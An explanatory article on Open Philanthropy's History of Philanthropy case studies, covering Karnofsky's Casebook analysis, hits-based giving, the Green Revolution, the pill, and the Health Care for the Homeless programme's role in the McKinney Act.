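# Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy case studies and their use in AI grantmaking

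## What was the History of Philanthropy project, and why did a grantmaker start it?

The History of Philanthropy project is a programme of historical research that the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy began in 2013, while it was still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Staff read what historians had written about past giving, paid historians to write new case studies, and in 2017 published their own study of how young fields grow. The project was small, but it ran while Open Philanthropy was working out how to spend money on risks from advanced artificial intelligence, and staff chose some of the cases in the 2017 study because they resembled the small group of people then working on those risks. It is hard to tell whether the history shaped that spending, because a funder can cite a lesson without acting on it, or act in line with a lesson it learned elsewhere.

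### The organisation and its names

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them and recommend them to donors of all sizes. *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (Karnofsky 2017) describes how in 2011 GiveWell opened an arm called GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving in any sector. GiveWell Labs partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and aimed its advice at a few very rich donors. It also dropped GiveWell's insistence on proven, scalable programmes and accepted debatable judgement calls where the possible gain was large.

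GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that "Open" meant both open to any cause and open about its reasoning. The project was only a brand at that point, and its staff formally worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became a separate company on 1 June 2017, by which time most of the staff worked on either GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that the tie to GiveWell had led some people to misunderstand what Open Philanthropy was looking to fund, and he did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable work to harm GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness and relative lack of controversy. The new company employed researchers and recommended grants, which Good Ventures or a similar charitable vehicle paid.

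On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the main reason was that outsiders treated the old name as a synonym for Good Ventures, although the organisation had begun to advise many other donors. Staff also felt that they no longer worked as openly as the old name implied, because publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert had not scaled. In an essay of the same day, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

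### What a foundation can buy

A foundation holds a donor's money and gives it away as grants. Much of that money buys countable things, such as meals or hospital beds. The History of Philanthropy project was mostly about spending with less direct results.

A field is a group of people who work on a shared set of questions or aims, with their own jobs, meetings, journals or organisations. One example is AI safety, the research that tries to make AI systems reliable and faithful to human intentions. Field-building is spending meant to increase the number, skill and standing of the people in a field. A foundation that pays for doctoral fellowships and an annual conference is doing this, while one that pays a laboratory to test a single drug is not. Advocacy is work to change law, policy or public opinion, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts' campaign for the drug-safety law that Congress passed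 in 2012.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funder's money. Suppose a foundation opens a clinic in a town where the council would have opened the same clinic two years later. Even if the clinic runs for fifty years, the foundation's counterfactual impact is two years of care, plus whatever the council did with the money it saved. This impact is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened in the town without the foundation.

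Funders also differ in how much they steer. Good Ventures' *Notable Lessons from the Open Philanthropy Project* describes a spectrum from passive to active. A passive funder chooses among proposals that others bring, for example through an open call. An active funder develops a strategy, or helps to, and then looks for people to carry it out. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group on taxes and budgets, began through active funding. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy Case Study* on its founding traces the idea to a foundation director, Dick Boone. Good Ventures saw large advantages in passive funding because a good grantee knows its field better than the funder does. But it concluded that some active strategy was necessary because non-profits tend to propose what they think funders already want.

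### The missing literature

GiveWell had always relied on track records. To judge a charity that hands out mosquito nets, its staff looked at the results of similar programmes. GiveWell Labs, its new arm, wanted the same sort of information about lobbying, research and institution-building, where randomised trials are rare, so it looked to the past. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *Philanthropy's Success Stories* that the first item on the new arm's agenda was to get a broad view of philanthropy, including its history. He found little on the history worth reading. The best source he found was the Casebook, a set of 100 short accounts of foundation initiatives that its compilers judged highly successful.

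GiveWell most wanted to know what part philanthropy had played in a success, which short accounts left out. When a foundation funds a campaign and the law then changes, the foundation's own account tends to treat the change as a result of its funding. In his plan for the project, Hassenfeld complained that existing work either covered a different subject or lacked the depth to separate philanthropy's role from that of other factors. Open Philanthropy later republished the plan from GiveWell's blog and dates it to April 2013 in its *Blog Posts* index.

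It is an exploratory document. Hassenfeld had spoken to about 15 journalists, academics and think-tank staff, among them the political scientists Steven Teles and Rob Reich and the historian Stanley Katz, and reported broad agreement that little of the right kind existed. He listed things that GiveWell might pay for:

- an annotated bibliography covering academic work, think-tank papers and foundation archives, and reviews of the literature on particular topics
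- a list of the 20 most important philanthropic successes of the last 25 years
- a list of 20 major failures, meaning large sums spent with disappointing results
- case studies of these successes and failures, at about 10,000 words each
- journalism on philanthropy as it happened, such as sending a reporter to visit charities in the field

The case studies were meant to cover what part philanthropy played in a change, what else contributed, who opposed it and how, and what good the change did. For 2013, Hassenfeld had "a very rough benchmark" of spending up to $250,000, which he counted as a research cost rather than as giving.

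The recorded grants for that year came to much less. Good Ventures' *Research into the History of Philanthropy and Policy Advocacy* records $20,000 to GiveWell in June 2013 for the history and a separate inquiry into policy advocacy. Good Ventures gave another $50,000 that month towards an update of *Millions Saved*, the Center for Global Development's work on successes in global health. GiveWell may have paid its consultants from other funds, so $70,000 is a minimum. The journalism never really started. By early 2014 GiveWell was putting less emphasis on it, because it could not easily find writers with the time or interest.

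### What Soskis found when he looked

The first person GiveWell hired for the project was Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy with a doctorate from Columbia University, who began consulting in early 2013. His first job was to test the complaint that had prompted the project. According to *GiveWell Project Review* (Soskis 2013), he compiled a list of hundreds of titles from the notes and bibliographies of a few standard works, then looked at the dozens that seemed most likely to deal seriously with impact. He found that only "a small handful" did so fully.

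Soskis distinguished three senses of impact, which he found historians seldom kept apart: mechanistic, humanitarian and reproductive. If a foundation pays nurses to vaccinate children in schools, the mechanistic question is whether the nurses gave the vaccinations, the humanitarian question is whether the vaccinations did good on balance, and the reproductive question is whether the state took the scheme over. A full account would cover all three and consider who else might have brought about the same result. Many books handled one sense well, but few discussed counterfactuals, and Soskis was struck by how readily historians settled for vagueness about cause.

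He had several explanations. Most histories of philanthropy cover a whole institution over decades and give any one programme only a few pages. Recent foundation archives are often closed to scholars. Causes are also easier to trace in the early twentieth century, when there were few foundations and government was small, so a body like the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission could be the largest force in its area. After the Second World War, foundations increasingly tried to get other institutions, especially government, to act. Historians documented the discussions inside the foundation closely but failed to trace how a programme got from there to the agency that adopted it.

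The existing histories were weakest on how philanthropy spread ideas. Histories of conservative foundations credited them with spreading welfare reform or school choice, citing book sales and prizes as evidence, but hardly any of the works Soskis read traced an idea from its origin to a law. This gap was a problem for funders of research and new fields, because they are mostly paying for ideas. Soskis wondered whether some scholars had decided that the question of causation was too hard to answer, or had no answer.

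Soskis called his choice of books for the survey "somewhat impressionistic and unsystematic", and he looked at most of them only briefly. But he was picking the works most likely to prove him wrong, and the senior scholars he consulted had the same impression. The larger limit is that he concentrated on books written from a funder's point of view. He suspected that the better causal stories were in histories of movements and institutions, where foundations play a minor part. The book that people had most often recommended to Hassenfeld, Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, was also a history of a movement. So the gap was real in the history of philanthropy but less certain in history at large.

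### The authors and their work

The project then turned to case studies. Soskis later wrote in *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project* that he wanted to describe in as much detail as he could how funders had their effect, and to find out how much anyone could claim from the historical record. GiveWell's *The first case study from our history of philanthropy project* (2014) acknowledged that his first study, on a programme of health care for homeless people, gave a more complicated picture than the Casebook's short version. GiveWell also published its staff's internal review of the study.

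Other consultants included Tamara Mann Tweel, another Columbia PhD, who worked on medicines; Suzanne Kahn, who worked on the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities; and the historian Paul Rubinson, who worked on the nuclear cases. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, wrote the 2017 report on early field growth, the only study in the series directly connected to AI.

In December 2017 Open Philanthropy tried to hand the work on by recommending a grant to the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation that Soskis had joined that January. Muehlhauser was one of the two staff who investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy expected six to eight literature reviews and case studies, and hoped that the institute would eventually produce many more with little supervision. The grant was $265,833 according to one version of its page, which carries a note that the figure changed in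 October 2022, and $365,833 according to Good Ventures' list of grants tagged "History of Philanthropy". Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* inventory lists three pieces under the grant: a review by Rubinson of the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, a study by Maoz Brown of funding for American student movements, and a review by the historian David Austin Walsh of conservative giving to universities. Rubinson's second nuclear study, which is on the Urban Institute's website, brings the total to four, so the institute did not produce the volume of work Open Philanthropy had hoped for.

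Open Philanthropy also supported HistPhil, a blog on the history of philanthropy that Soskis edits with Katz and Maribel Morey. It paid for this as part of Soskis's consulting, so the support does not appear in its grants database. The Hewlett Foundation and Carnegie Corporation backed the same work. Hewlett gave $150,000 to the Urban Institute's history programme in 2021, and part of Carnegie's 2022 grant to the institute went to HistPhil. Two smaller grants were meant to interest historians in the subject, $25,000 for a workshop at the Rockefeller Archive Center in 2014 and $2,000 for a prize in 2015.

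Open Philanthropy announced most of the later studies in blog posts. Karnofsky (2016) introduced Soskis's study of the Center for Global Development, a think tank on aid and poverty. Karnofsky (2018) announced Tweel's second study, Muehlhauser (2018) announced Kahn's second, and Karnofsky (2018) announced the one on marriage equality. Karnofsky (2019) announced the Pugwash study. Walsh's review was out by July 2019, when the John Locke Foundation's *Martin Center column questions claims about higher education's rightward transformation* (2019) reproduced a free-market critic's attack calling it "bizarre".

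| Date of publication | Author | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Soskis | Survey and annotated bibliography of the literature | Consultant |
| Undated (one before March 2014) | Soskis | Four literature reviews: health-care reform, tobacco, health care for the homeless, the Nunn-Lugar Act on Soviet weapons | Consultant |
| Undated | Bentley Allan | Annotated bibliography on climate change as a governance issue | Consultant |
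| March 2014 | Soskis | Health Care for the Homeless programme | Consultant |
| May 2015 | Tweel | Pew and drug-safety legislation | Consultant |
| September 2015 | Soskis | Affordable Care Act | Consultant |
| May 2016 | Kahn | Founding of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities | Consultant |
| June 2016 | Soskis | Founding of the Center for Global Development | Consultant |
| 2017 | Muehlhauser | Early growth of fields | Staff |
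| January 2018 | Tweel | Clinton Health Access Initiative and the price of HIV drugs | Consultant |
| February 2018 | Kahn | The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and state tax credits for low earners | Consultant |
| September 2018 | Soskis | Marriage equality | Consultant |
| April 2019 | Rubinson | Pugwash conferences | Urban Institute grant |
| By July 2019 | Walsh | Conservative philanthropy in higher education | Urban Institute grant |
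| Undated | Brown | Student movements | Urban Institute grant |
| February 2021 (file date) | Rubinson | Nuclear nonproliferation and threat reduction | Commissioned directly |

Neither list of 20 from the 2013 plan is in the inventory. Reports could also be published years after the research was done. Tweel wrote in HistPhil (2016) that she had finished her study of HIV drugs a year earlier, but Open Philanthropy did not post it until January 2018. Its staff could therefore have known a study's findings long before the public did, so we can't tell from a report's publication date whether the findings came too late to influence a grant.

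The grants in Good Ventures' list total about $463,000, or roughly 0.01% of the $4 billion. The list leaves out the historians' consulting fees, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

### Where the project stands in 2026

Coefficient Giving writes on its current project page, "We continue to commission case studies", and credits the research with deepening its understanding of how funders took risks and built new fields. But the latest dated study in its inventory is Rubinson's, from 2021. The inventory may be out of date, or commissioned work may not have been published yet.

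The new studies that are publicly documented are GiveWell's, which it commissioned itself by turning again to Soskis and the Urban Institute. GiveWell's *Urban Institute — History of Philanthropy Case Studies (October 2024)* records $50,000 in October 2024 for two studies, another $10,000 in January 2026, and $120,000 more in June 2026 for about five studies of how international health-financing bodies were created and are governed. By October 2026 the institute had published one study, Cordelia Kenney's account of how countries came to adopt artemisinin-based combination drugs for malaria. When GiveWell made the grant, its main worry was that the studies might not be relevant to any decision it had to make.

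## How did a list of past successes lead to "hits-based giving"?

*Casebook for The Foundation* (Fleishman, Kohler and Schindler, 2007) describes 100 initiatives, from the 1901 founding of the institute that became Rockefeller University to a 2002 health project. They include Carnegie's public libraries, the Pap smear and *Sesame Street*. In early 2012, before GiveWell hired any historian, Holden Karnofsky did a small study of these cases. He entered all 100 in a spreadsheet and coded each by sector, type of grant and who stood to benefit.

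He used this last column to ask why, if a change was worth making, it had taken a philanthropist to make it rather than the people who stood to gain.

| Who or what the project served | Cases |
|---|---|
| Education | 27 |
| Research for public use | 24 |
| Disadvantaged people | 18 |
| The environment | 8 |
| Better government services | 8 |
| Organisations or movements that customers or communities later paid for themselves | 6 |
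| Coordination between nations | 3 |
| Health education for the general public | 2 |
| Too general to classify | 2 |
| Government support for public radio | 1 |

The counts add up to 99, one short of the total. For most rows the answer is fairly clear. Poor people lack money and influence, and forests have no political influence of their own. A laboratory that publishes a discovery cannot charge everyone who uses it, so too few people pay for research. Karnofsky was more puzzled by the 14 cases in which philanthropists improved government services or started something that later covered its own costs, such as the Grameen Bank. He guessed that the funders had found, or believed they had found, other people doing their jobs badly.

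### What Karnofsky took from the cases

Of the 100 cases, the 14 that most impressed Karnofsky include nine of the 22 from before 1950 (41%) and five of the 78 from after it (6%). He suggested that the space for doing good had become more crowded. US government spending on health rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009, and spending on education from 1.07% to 6.16%. In 1927 the Commonwealth Fund, a private foundation, could pilot a programme of rural hospitals, and Karnofsky saw few openings like that today. He may be right, but the list is weak evidence for it, because a programme from 1910 had to stay famous for almost a century to get into the Casebook, while one from 1995 needed only to look good a decade later.

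Karnofsky was surprised by how often foundations had changed what universities taught. The Carnegie Foundation backed the Flexner Report on medical schools, and the Ford Foundation backed business education and the study of world regions. Universities had generally changed in the way the funder wanted, though Karnofsky thought the long-term benefit was unclear in most cases.

His most influential conclusion was an intuition that "the choice of sector is the most important choice a funder makes". He saw foundations choosing important and overlooked problems, but hardly any case in which a clever strategy seemed crucial. He allowed that the compilers' approach might explain this pattern, and a case study of a few pages does leave little room to describe tactics. He also found a wide variety of sectors but much less variety in types of grant, which would fit equally well with the opposite view,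 that a few methods work in almost any sector. Without failed projects to compare, the list can't show which view is right. Open Philanthropy still wrote in its list of lessons, as of September 2025, that choosing focus areas "may well be the most important" step for a funder.

Karnofsky had limited trust in the Casebook. One chapter implicitly credited the Rockefeller Foundation with slower population growth, which he thought had better explanations, and another did not try to show that a foundation's data on child welfare had changed anything. He called his own notes "only loose impressions", but GiveWell used them as a starting point for choosing causes. Its next step, in *What large-scale philanthropy focuses on today*, was to look at what foundations were then funding and what they might be overlooking.

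### The argument for hits

Four years later, Karnofsky drew a bolder conclusion from the same history. Open Philanthropy published his essay on hits-based giving in April 2016, the same year it made AI risk a high priority. Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants may fail, since a few very large successes can justify the whole set. Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

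The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The risky grant's expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the safe one's. A funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them, and should prefer the risky grant if its best case were any larger.

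One such risky grant will probably save nobody, but a funder who makes 50 unrelated ones can expect five successes and has a 99.5% chance of at least one. The approach therefore suits a very large donor. However, the expected value depends heavily on the probability of success, which the funder has to guess. If the true chance is 1%, the expected value falls to 50 deaths averted, a tenth of what the safe grant achieves, and few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

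Expected value alone does not favour risk, so Karnofsky needed reasons to think that the best opportunities are risky ones. He gave three:

- **History.** In at least a few cases, a funder had backed something with no clear reason to expect success, and the result was large enough to make up for many failures. His examples were the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and the conservative legal movement in the United States.
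- **Comparative advantage.** Foundations have less money than governments and investors, but they do not need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience. They can therefore wait decades or back ideas that only specialists understand.
- **Venture capital.** Investors in start-ups already work this way, and a few big winners pay for the rest.

The historical examples were one part of the argument for hits-based giving, and only some of them appear in the Casebook. It includes the Green Revolution and conservative legal work, but not the pill, an example Karnofsky took from a book by the journalist Jonathan Eig.

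Karnofsky went on to list principles that he thought sensible elsewhere but wrong for hits-based giving. Under this approach Open Philanthropy would not:

- require strong evidence before funding something, because good evidence usually takes a sustained and well-funded effort, so a funder who insists on it ends up with ideas that others have already backed
- look for a high probability of success
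- defer to experts or conventional wisdom, though Karnofsky wanted staff to know both and thought it a bad sign if no expert at all agreed with them
- avoid controversy or conflict with organised opponents
- expect to justify each grant fully in writing, in case staff shied away from grants that were hard to explain
- put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual "bubbles"
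- avoid the appearance, and some of the real risk, of being overconfident and underinformed

The point about bubbles applied to Karnofsky himself. He belonged to the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and he lived with friends from it. If he excluded friends from advising him or seeking grants, he would lose some of the people whose judgement he most valued, so he proposed to disclose such ties to decision-makers and to look hard for counterarguments.

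That left a set of looser tests. Staff would ask whether a problem was important, whether others neglected it and whether money could make progress on it. They would imagine the best and worst plausible outcomes, learn the subject deeply or find someone trustworthy who had, and then support strong leaders with few conditions. He also wanted very few people to make each decision, because he thought compromise among many seldom leads to an extraordinary grant.

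By late 2017, Open Philanthropy had a rule for how convinced the people approving a grant had to be. According to its transcript *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event December 4, 2017* (2018), Karnofsky told donors that he and Cari Tuna, who approved the grants, wanted to be convinced by half of a programme officer's spending. For another 40%, they only had to see how a better-informed person might think the grant was a good idea. The officer could spend the last 10% at their own discretion unless Karnofsky and Tuna saw a serious problem.

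The past cases suggested to Karnofsky that hits exist, but his method came mostly from general reasoning about neglected ideas and may not have come from history at all. In the 2016 essay he admitted that he did not know enough about the people behind past hits to say much with confidence about how to find more. He also did not know how often such bets succeed. That December, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to have it done.

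### The Green Revolution

The Green Revolution was the rapid spread of high-yielding wheat, rice and maize through Asia and Latin America, mostly from the mid-1960s. Toenniessen (2016), who worked on agriculture at the Rockefeller Foundation from 1971 to 2013, gives an insider's account in *A Practitioner’s History of the Green Revolution*.

The idea came from John Ferrell, who ran the foundation's public health work in Mexico and thought that better harvests would improve health and give local governments something to tax. The foundation's leaders resisted for years but gave way around 1940. The Second World War was then limiting the foundation's work in Europe and Asia, and Henry Wallace, the incoming US vice-president and a seed specialist, supported the plan after touring Mexican farms. The foundation sent three experts to survey Mexican agriculture in 1941, and field research began in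 1943 in an office within the Mexican agriculture ministry. By 1945 the office had seven Rockefeller scientists and 22 Mexican ones.

Norman Borlaug, who led the wheat team, grew one generation in northern Mexico in winter and the next in the southern highlands in summer. This halved the time needed to breed a variety and favoured plants that could grow in any season. He then crossed his tall, disease-resistant wheats with plants descended from a Japanese dwarf variety. The offspring had short, stiff stems that could carry heavy heads of grain. With irrigation and fertiliser, they yielded two to three times as much as traditional wheat. Mexico released them to farmers in 1962.

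In the Philippines, the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations and the government set up an institute to do the same for rice, and it released its first great success, IR8, in 1966. India and Pakistan imported shiploads of the new seed, lent farmers money for fertiliser and guaranteed a minimum price for grain. Toenniessen writes that Pakistan grew enough wheat for itself by 1968, and India enough cereals by 1974.

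Philanthropy Roundtable's *Averting Millions of Deaths by Starvation* puts the Rockefeller Foundation's spending at $600 million over 50 years. Other foundations, national aid agencies and the governments of Mexico and Asia also paid. Borlaug did not claim sole credit either. The historian Nick Cullather recalls in History News Network's *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy* that Borlaug disliked the title "father of the green revolution" and knew that no single scientist had earned it.

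The case fits hits-based giving less well than Karnofsky implied. The Rockefeller Foundation had decades of experience with farm programmes in the American South, commissioned an expert survey before it started, and ran the work with its own scientists instead of giving a visionary outsider a free hand. In 1948, five years after the research began, Mexico needed no imported maize for the first time in 35 years, so funding the work from then on did not carry a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

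The Green Revolution fits better on neglect. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender point out in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021) that colonial governments had mostly studied export crops such as sugar. Around 1960, India's entire rice programme made at most a few dozen crosses a year, while breeders at the new institute in the Philippines soon averaged over 2,500. So it is reasonable to think that the foundations brought the new varieties forward by some years, though nobody knows how many.

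Gollin and colleagues also made one of the best attempts to measure the effect of the new varieties. They first estimated how much the new seeds raised yields by comparing crops within each of 90 developing countries, before and after breeders released a high-yielding variety of each crop. They then predicted each country's gains from what it had been growing beforehand. Countries that already grew a lot of wheat or rice benefited early for reasons that had little to do with their own policies, so comparing them with countries that grew cassava or sorghum gives a reasonable estimate of the varieties' effect. They estimated that the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that income per head in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010 if the Green Revolution had come ten years later. These estimates cover all the new varieties, including many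 that were publicly funded, and they did not try to work out Rockefeller's share.

### A billion lives?

In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky quoted Wikipedia's description of the Green Revolution as "credited with saving over a billion people from starvation". In his 2017 talk, he called the figure "widely believed". *Seven Philanthropic Wins* (Budiman 2024), on Open Philanthropy's website, presented it as an estimate without saying who had made it.

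Other published estimates of the lives Borlaug saved vary widely. One entry in Philanthropy Roundtable's almanac of great giving has "up to a billion", while another, *Green Revolution*, has "hundreds of millions". Easterbrook's *Forgotten benefactor of humanity* (1997) has "literally millions of lives" in its summary line. Econlib (2014), on an economics blog that otherwise admires Borlaug, called the billion an apparent exaggeration. According to MPR News' *On Norman Borlaug* (2009), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone denied that Borlaug had saved anyone, and argued that the legend had suited the US government in the Cold War and now suits the biotechnology industry.

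Any such number depends on a guess about what people would have done with less food, such as clearing more land or importing more grain. Gollin and colleagues found that the new varieties tended to reduce the area under cultivation, so farmers probably would have used more land without them. They also found that a ten-year delay in the new varieties would have added 223 million people to the developing world's population by 2010, because higher incomes led families to have fewer children. The new seeds could still have saved lives, and in an earlier version of the paper, Gollin and colleagues reported that both births and deaths fell. But nobody can use population growth to count the lives saved.

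Infant deaths are a better guide. The review *The economics of malnutrition* (2022) cites a 2020 study by von der Goltz and colleagues, who found that modern crop varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. If developing countries had 100 million births a year and the full effect lasted 30 years, the varieties would have prevented between 72 million and 159 million infant deaths. This rough calculation leaves out older children and adults, and it probably overstates the effect on infants because the seeds spread gradually. It suggests that the Green Revolution saved tens of millions of lives, and perhaps more than a hundred million, but it doesn't support a figure of a billion.

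Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on the figure of a billion, though. In his worked example, $1 million prevents 500 deaths, or $2,000 per death. He told the 2017 audience that it would be fine to try ten things like the Green Revolution and have only one work. Ten programmes at $600 million each would cost $6 billion, so the one success would have to prevent 3 million deaths to match $2,000 per death. If the $600 million mixes dollars from different decades, adjusting for inflation could make that threshold several times higher. The Green Revolution probably still meets it, even if philanthropy gets only a modest share of the credit.

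Karnofsky noted that he had chosen his examples for the size of their impact, not for whether it was positive, so including the Green Revolution did not imply that it was good overall. Harwood, in *Development policy and history*, argues that it raised output but largely failed to relieve rural poverty. Nally (2016), in *The Green Revolution as Philanthropy*, lists exhausted soils, lost crop diversity and the replacement of small farmers by large commercial ones. Gains in national income do not rule out such harm, since average income can rise while smallholders lose their land. Nally wrote for HistPhil, a blog that Open Philanthropy supported. Its editors introduced their series of posts, *The Green Revolution*, by suggesting that scholars and practitioners were further apart on this than on any other philanthropic initiative.

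### The contraceptive pill

The birth control pill is a clearer example of one donor backing an idea that others avoided. Katharine McCormick, a women's rights advocate, began funding research on an oral contraceptive in the early 1950s, with advice from Margaret Sanger, the founder of Planned Parenthood. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill in 1960.

Karnofsky, following Eig, wrote that McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early-stage research on the pill. Budiman made the weaker claim that she paid for most of its development. The difference matters for her counterfactual impact, because without her the work might have stopped if no one else was willing to pay, but only slowed if she was the largest of several funders. Neither account gives the sum she spent, so readers can't make even the rough estimate of return that is possible for the Green Revolution.

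Karnofsky explained McCormick's influence by saying that birth control was so controversial that government and other funders neglected the research. That is plausible, and it supports his principle that a funder looking for hits should not avoid controversy. But the controversy did not stop a drug company, G. D. Searle, from bringing the pill to market, so a company might eventually have paid for the early research too. McCormick may have brought the pill forward by some years, and even a few years would be a large benefit for a drug that so many women wanted.

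### The missing summary and the seven rooms

In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy expected to publish an updated summary of what it had learned from the history of philanthropy by the end of that year. The summary seems never to have appeared. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of lessons, which would very likely have included it, had only four entries on history: the 2012 post on the Casebook, the 2017 report on early field growth, a post on funders who start organisations, and one on the track record of giving aimed at policy. Readers who wanted an overview of past successes still had to rely on the "loose impressions" of 2012.

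The closest thing to a later overview is Budiman's July 2024 post about seven successes that had rooms named after them in Open Philanthropy's San Francisco office: the Green Revolution, the pill, *Sesame Street*, the Nunn-Lugar Act on Soviet weapons, marriage equality, deworming and cage-free eggs. Budiman wrote that the history had made Open Philanthropy more ambitious. The post is more a celebration than an analysis, and two of the seven were not entirely other people's successes, since Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the cage-free egg campaigns and Good Ventures had made a few small grants for marriage equality.

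For more on the Green Revolution, Budiman sent readers to an article in *Political Geography*, probably Nally and Taylor's *The politics of self-help*. Nally and Taylor are far more critical than the post. They use the Rockefeller archives to argue that fear of population growth, peasant revolt and communism also drove the foundation, and that it set out to turn peasants into entrepreneurs.

Budiman qualified only one entry, deworming. Between 1910 and 1920, a Rockefeller campaign nearly eliminated hookworm, an intestinal parasite, from the American South, and later research linked the campaign to better school attendance and higher earnings. Open Philanthropy now pays for deworming drugs in poor countries. Budiman conceded that the long-run effects might be close to zero, but thought the treatment was cheap enough that the chance of a large benefit made it worth paying for.

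## What did the commissioned historians find about foundations and policy change?

The historians Open Philanthropy commissioned credited foundations with a part in some very large changes, but often a smaller or less clear part than the funders' admirers had claimed. They mostly studied laws and the organisations that try to change them, whereas two of the three hits that Karnofsky cited in 2016, the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill, were new products. Credit is harder to assign for laws, because legislators and judges decide them and a foundation is at best one of many influences.

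### How the historians worked

For his first two studies, Soskis reviewed the published literature and then interviewed participants. *History of Health Care for the Homeless* (Soskis, 2014) draws on twelve interviews. Open Philanthropy's *Health Care for the Homeless Deep-Dive Source List* (2013) includes the foundation official who had supervised the programme, the doctor whose methods it copied, a lobbyist for homeless people and a congressional aide who had worked with the lobbyists. Soskis compared their memories with bills, committee hearings and the Congressional Record to establish who did what and when. He then used this account to judge what would probably have happened without the foundations.

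Soskis's second study, *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, was much larger. He relied on 36 interviews, books by campaigners, and evaluations that the funders had commissioned.

The method has weaknesses. People in the first study were recalling events almost 30 years old, and some contradicted each other. Health reform was recent, but many of the people Soskis spoke to insisted on anonymity, and he had little success interviewing staff who still worked in Congress. He therefore couldn't check some of what campaigners and foundation officials told him about their dealings with lawmakers. Many of these witnesses also had a stake in the conclusions. Judging what would have happened without the foundations meant weighing rival explanations, and Soskis often left the question open.

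### Health Care for the Homeless

In December 1983 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, and the Pew Memorial Trust invited cities to propose ways to bring medical care to homeless people. Each city could submit only one application, which had to come from a citywide coalition that had the mayor's support and committed to treating at least 1,500 people a year. The foundations spent $25 million over four years on 19 coalitions, 14 of which had not existed before the invitation.

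This was a demonstration programme, in which the funders paid for a service in a few places in the hope that a government would take it over. In June 1987 Congress passed the McKinney Act, the first major federal law on homelessness in more than half a century. One of its 17 programmes extended Health Care for the Homeless nationally, to 108 cities.

The Casebook says that the $25 million initiative "probably did not cause the McKinney Act" but helped to shape it. It also says, less cautiously, that the initiative "almost certainly led to federal legislation". Open Philanthropy's *RWJF-PEW HCHP Report* (2013), Soskis's preliminary review of the literature, quotes that second line. Karnofsky had already taken the stronger view in 2012. In a post on the Casebook, which Open Philanthropy republished, he credited foundations with successfully advocating for federal legislation on health care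 for the homeless.

In his 2013 review, Soskis first thought that people in government would probably not have taken up the issue without the foundations' programme, though he admitted there was little evidence either way. His account changed after the interviews.

In the late 1970s Mitch Snyder's Community for Creative Nonviolence began staging occupations and public fasts in Washington to draw attention to homelessness. In early 1986 Snyder's group and the National Coalition for the Homeless drafted a bill covering emergency relief, prevention and long-term housing, but they struggled to find sponsors. David Bley, an aide to a Seattle congressman, recalled that Snyder wrote to every member of Congress and that Bley was apparently the only person to reply. The bill reached both houses that June. It included $140 million for health care, clearly modelled on the foundations' programme, although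 the activists had no formal relationship with either foundation.

The activists then cut their demands to $500 million in emergency winter aid, and Snyder and others camped on a heating grate outside the Capitol. Democrats had just won control of the Senate, and the new Speaker of the House promised to move the bill quickly. President Reagan signed it in July 1987, at night, to show his reluctance.

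The foundations had helped get their model into the bill. Drew Altman, who oversaw the programme at Robert Wood Johnson, had put Andy Schneider, an aide on the House health subcommittee, on its advisory committee. Schneider led the subcommittee's rewrite of the health section in 1987. The programme also had data on nearly 60,000 patients. Jim Wright, a sociologist whose team held the records, recalled that a foundation official called in the summer of 1986 to ask for early results because Congress was interested. One congressional aide wanted to know how many homeless people already had Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for the poor. The figure was much higher than the aide had assumed, so the new programme would cost less.

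Several accounts repeated a story that Congress had copied the foundations' call for proposals almost word for word. Soskis compared the two documents, found only a basic resemblance, and suspected the story was "something of a philanthropic urban myth".

Soskis concluded that the activists got the law passed and the foundations supplied a ready model for one part of it. Maria Foscarinis, who had lobbied for the bill, gave the funders even less credit, telling him that their programme "happened to be there and available for insertion". Soskis replied in effect that picking a problem just before it becomes politically ripe is an achievement in itself. It's hard to know how much of this was foresight. Wright remembered Robert Wood Johnson staff talking about shaming Congress into action, but the doctor who directed the programme had no idea it would lead to a federal law, and the official in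 charge at Pew had expected cities and states to take over the cost.

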